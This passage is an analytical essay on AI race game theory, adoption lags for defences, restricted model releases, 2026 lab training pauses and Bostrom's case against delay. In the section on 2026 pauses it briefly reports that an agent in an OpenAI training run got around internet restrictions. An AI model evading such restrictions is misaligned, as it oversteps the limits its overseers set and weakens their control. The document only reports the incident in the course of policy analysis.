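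Dalrymple assigns a value of 0 to an accident and 1 to winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident. He assumes a 50 percent chance of an accident with mainstream AI and a 0.6 percent chance with a safe design. A player with a safe design beats a mainstream rival only 5 percent of the time. If the mainstream rival wins and avoids an accident, the loser still gets a tenth of the winner's value. A player who loses to a safe design gives up almost no value, because Dalrymple expects a safe winner to share the benefits.

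The safe design has a price, which is lost income. For T years, until the acute risk period ends, players who choose it get only a share α0 of what unrestricted AI would earn. After that they get everything. Over the whole future, they keep this share of mainstream AI's value:

α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

γ is 1/1.0533, so next year's income is worth about 5 percent less than this year's. Dalrymple took the rate from American interest rates at the time. The first term is the income during the wait, and the second is the full income afterwards, discounted because it comes later. If α0 is 16.9 percent and T is ten years, γ^T is about 0.595 and α is about 66 percent.

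ARIA gives these payoffs for the ten-year case:

| Own choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The mainstream player wins in 95 percent of cases, and half of those end in an accident, which accounts for 0.475 of the 0.51. The cases in which the safe player wins and shares add about 0.03.

This is a stag hunt. A player who expects the other to be safe prefers the 0.66 from being safe to the 0.51 from racing, and one who expects the other to race prefers the 0.28 from racing to the 0.08 from being safe. Both being safe and both racing are therefore stable outcomes.

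Dalrymple gives α0 as 16.9 percent in the text, 16.6 percent in a caption, and 20 percent in a description of the main chart in his accessible version. The difference hardly matters, because even an α0 of 20 percent raises α only to 68 percent.

### Adoption lag as part of the wait

The acute risk period ends only when defences are in use, so T has to include the adoption lag. The table applies the same formula and assumptions to other waiting times. The last column shows how confident a player must be, before choosing the safe design, that the other player will comply.

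| Wait T | Share kept, α | Payoff if both wait | Payoff for racing while the other waits | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 81% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 10 years | 66% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 57% |
| 15 years | 55% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 17 years | 51% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 97% |
| 20 years | 46% | 0.46 | 0.50 | No level is enough |

After about 17.4 years, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma and an unenforced agreement collapses. Lengthening adoption from ten to fifteen years doesn't destroy the agreement, but it makes the agreement depend on far more trust.

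In the chart's description, T is the number of years of research and development needed. If Dalrymple's ten years cover only research, and operators then need seven to eleven more to install the defences, T is 17 to 21 years, and the agreement would be barely stable at best. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because some installation can overlap with research, but it shows how much the result depends on the installation lag, which the thesis doesn't estimate.

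Players also act on their beliefs, which the chart plots separately. Before the programme, people are assumed to expect 30 years of research and an α0 of 3 percent. They would then be in deadlock, where each player prefers a race even to an agreement that both sides keep. After a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6 percent, which is just enough to make the game a stag hunt. By the same calculation, each player would need to be about 87 percent confident that the other would cooperate, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt if they expected another year and a half of adoption lag.

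### Weaknesses of the model

Dalrymple calls the 50 percent chance of an accident "minimally confident" because it is the middle value between certain safety and certain disaster. It is not estimated from evidence. The stag hunt requires players to believe that the chance is above about 34 percent with a ten-year wait, or about 46 percent with a fifteen-year wait. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma in both cases. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, uses a similar model. Its writer adds in a comment that players who see very little risk can end up in deadlock if winning would help them more than losing would hurt them.

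The discount rate matters even more. The game remains a stag hunt for waits of up to about 91 years at a rate of 1 percent a year, but only nine and a half years at 10 percent. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that with ordinary economic rates, a successful programme could make it stable to hold off full superintelligence for about 12 years, and for much longer if people accepted the lower rates that are becoming more common in climate policy. But a company that has to repay investors will probably use a higher rate than a government planning for future generations.

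The model also has only two players. Suppose a company has five competitors, each independently 90 percent likely to comply, and a single cheat is enough to start the race. The chance that all five comply is 59 percent, which is just enough for a ten-year wait and far too little for a fifteen-year one.

All this assumes that each player can reasonably judge what the others are doing. Dalrymple calls this problem the assurance dilemma, and he meant the toolkit to help with it. Players would use it to check certificates from each other's AI systems proving that the systems followed internationally agreed rules. This might work well for declared systems, but a certificate for one system can't show that its owner has no second system in a hidden data centre. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared computers. The players would also have to adopt the checking tools before they could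 rely on them, so the agreement meant to allow time for adoption would itself be subject to adoption lag.

The model is too pessimistic because its players choose only once, whereas real governments could reconsider every year. If an agreement to wait fifteen years has held for five, only ten remain, and the confidence needed falls from 83 to 57 percent. The agreement is therefore most fragile in its early years, provided the end date doesn't keep being postponed.

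By May 2026 Ammann had stopped relying on such an agreement, because she thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. She lists this separately from AI's unexpectedly fast progress and doesn't say which of the players' beliefs or interests had changed. She was judging only the chance of consensus on one workflow, so a looser agreement, such as a limit on the largest training runs, might still be possible.

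### A head start for defenders

A developer can gain some time without a treaty by giving a dangerous new model to defenders first. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread to many users. People can use this period to prepare, though the developer doesn't prevent the spread.

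The length of the buffer depends on how soon others can build a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The buffer can also end sooner, because someone could steal the model or a less cautious competitor could release an equally capable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first success on a simulated company network within weeks, so Anthropic's restriction would have gained very little time if OpenAI had imposed none.

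Four to seven months can be enough for a software update. If a water company updates its pump controllers every 182 days and a fix is ready when the buffer begins, the company has about a two-thirds chance of installing it within four months and is certain to install it within seven. But the fix is seldom ready that early, as the backlog from Glasswing showed.

New equipment takes far longer. Crews who fit firewalls at two pumping stations a week can reach about 35 of the company's 300 stations in four months and 60 in seven. That assumes the firewalls are already certified, paid for and in the warehouse. If they are, and the company starts with its busiest stations, it can protect half its customers even in the four-month buffer. If it only begins its tender at the start of the buffer, it will probably not protect any customers in time.

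Buffers also overlap, because each new model brings further abilities and a new period of restricted access may start before defenders have dealt with the flaws the previous model found. So restricted release is worth having for software that one organisation can update remotely, but it doesn't add years to a deadline.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also stopped some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

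These pauses followed incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face and were meant to allow repairs to safeguards inside the laboratories. They were too short to help anyone install equipment elsewhere. By 1 December, just over two months after the last announcement, the UK AI Security Institute had already tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

If one company pauses, the deadline also moves by less than the length of the pause. If the leading developer is five months ahead and stops for a year, a competitor catches up after five months, so the danger arrives at most five months later. If a developer in second place stops, the date may not move at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that it is currently unclear who is ahead and that the lead is a few months.

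Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for much more in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate, and he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, a promise that is easier to keep than one to slow down.

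If Amodei got two full years, a deadline of October 2032, Metaculus's date for the first general AI system, would move to October 2034. If ARIA's toolkit is ready at the end of 2027 and governments order waterworks to install the firewall, coverage would come between the end of 2034 and the end of 2038. The firewall would still be late, by about two months in the best case and four years in the worst. The extra time would help more with a controller that a national grid operator can adopt in five years, which would arrive almost two years early instead of a few months late.

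The extra time would matter most inside the laboratories. A verified container that takes two years to adopt would be in use at the end of 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, the container would be two years late, and the two-year delay Amodei proposes would be just long enough. That delay could therefore be enough for tools with a short adoption lag, but tools that take longer to adopt would need a delay several times as long.

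These calculations assume that the delay doesn't also slow the tools. A pause in training new models could postpone better proof-writing AI, but existing models can write long proofs, and most of the firewall's lag comes from work in regulators' offices and pumping stations.

### The case against delay

The most general objection is that waiting also harms people. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. He compares building such an AI to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

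In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the AI kills everyone with probability x, it still lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) · 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If the AI added only 20 years to life expectancy, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

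People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. The launch date that maximises average life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or today if the formula gives a negative number. Take a 50 percent risk, as in Dalrymple's model. If research lowers the risk by 1 percent of its value each year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. At 10 percent a year they should wait 9.4 years, at 50 percent 3.9 years and at 90 percent 1.7 years. Long waits make sense only when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

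Bostrom assumes the risk falls smoothly, but some defences hardly reduce it until nearly every site has them. Suppose the defences need eight years to reach that coverage and do nothing before then. At the death rates he uses, about 18 percent of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the wait. If the risk is 50 percent now, waiting is still worthwhile, provided the defences bring it below about 40 percent. But if the risk is already less than about 18 percent, eight years is too long even if the defences would remove it completely. A shorter pause would be worse than either launching now or waiting the full eight years, since people would die during the pause and the launch would still come before the defences worked.

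These conclusions change if future generations count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified in theory if they make extinction less likely, because so many later lives depend on avoiding it. Anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a longer wait than is optimal in his 2026 model. He says the model doesn't imply any particular policy.

He sums up its practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of general AI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive during this pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work.

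This advice suits research better than installation. Having the finished AI in a laboratory may help people find its faults, but it doesn't get a grid regulator trained or a crew into a pumping station any sooner. For defences that are slow to install, a year before general AI is about as useful as a year after it. If developers hurry through the first stage and pause for two years in the second, there may be less time to install the firewall than if they had done neither.

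Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Secret or military projects might continue while open ones stop. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Governments might build powerful controls to enforce the pause, or never lift it. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one that they need more. He thinks these side effects are less likely if a leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions than if a government or treaty imposes a ban. But the developer can spend only a few months this way, which is shorter than almost any adoption lag outside the laboratories.

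He also argues that a pause on new models prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of existing ones. Waterworks would therefore need their firewalls during the pause as well. But a water company on a five-year spending plan would probably still be waiting for its next budget when a two-year pause ended, unless its regulator released money early.
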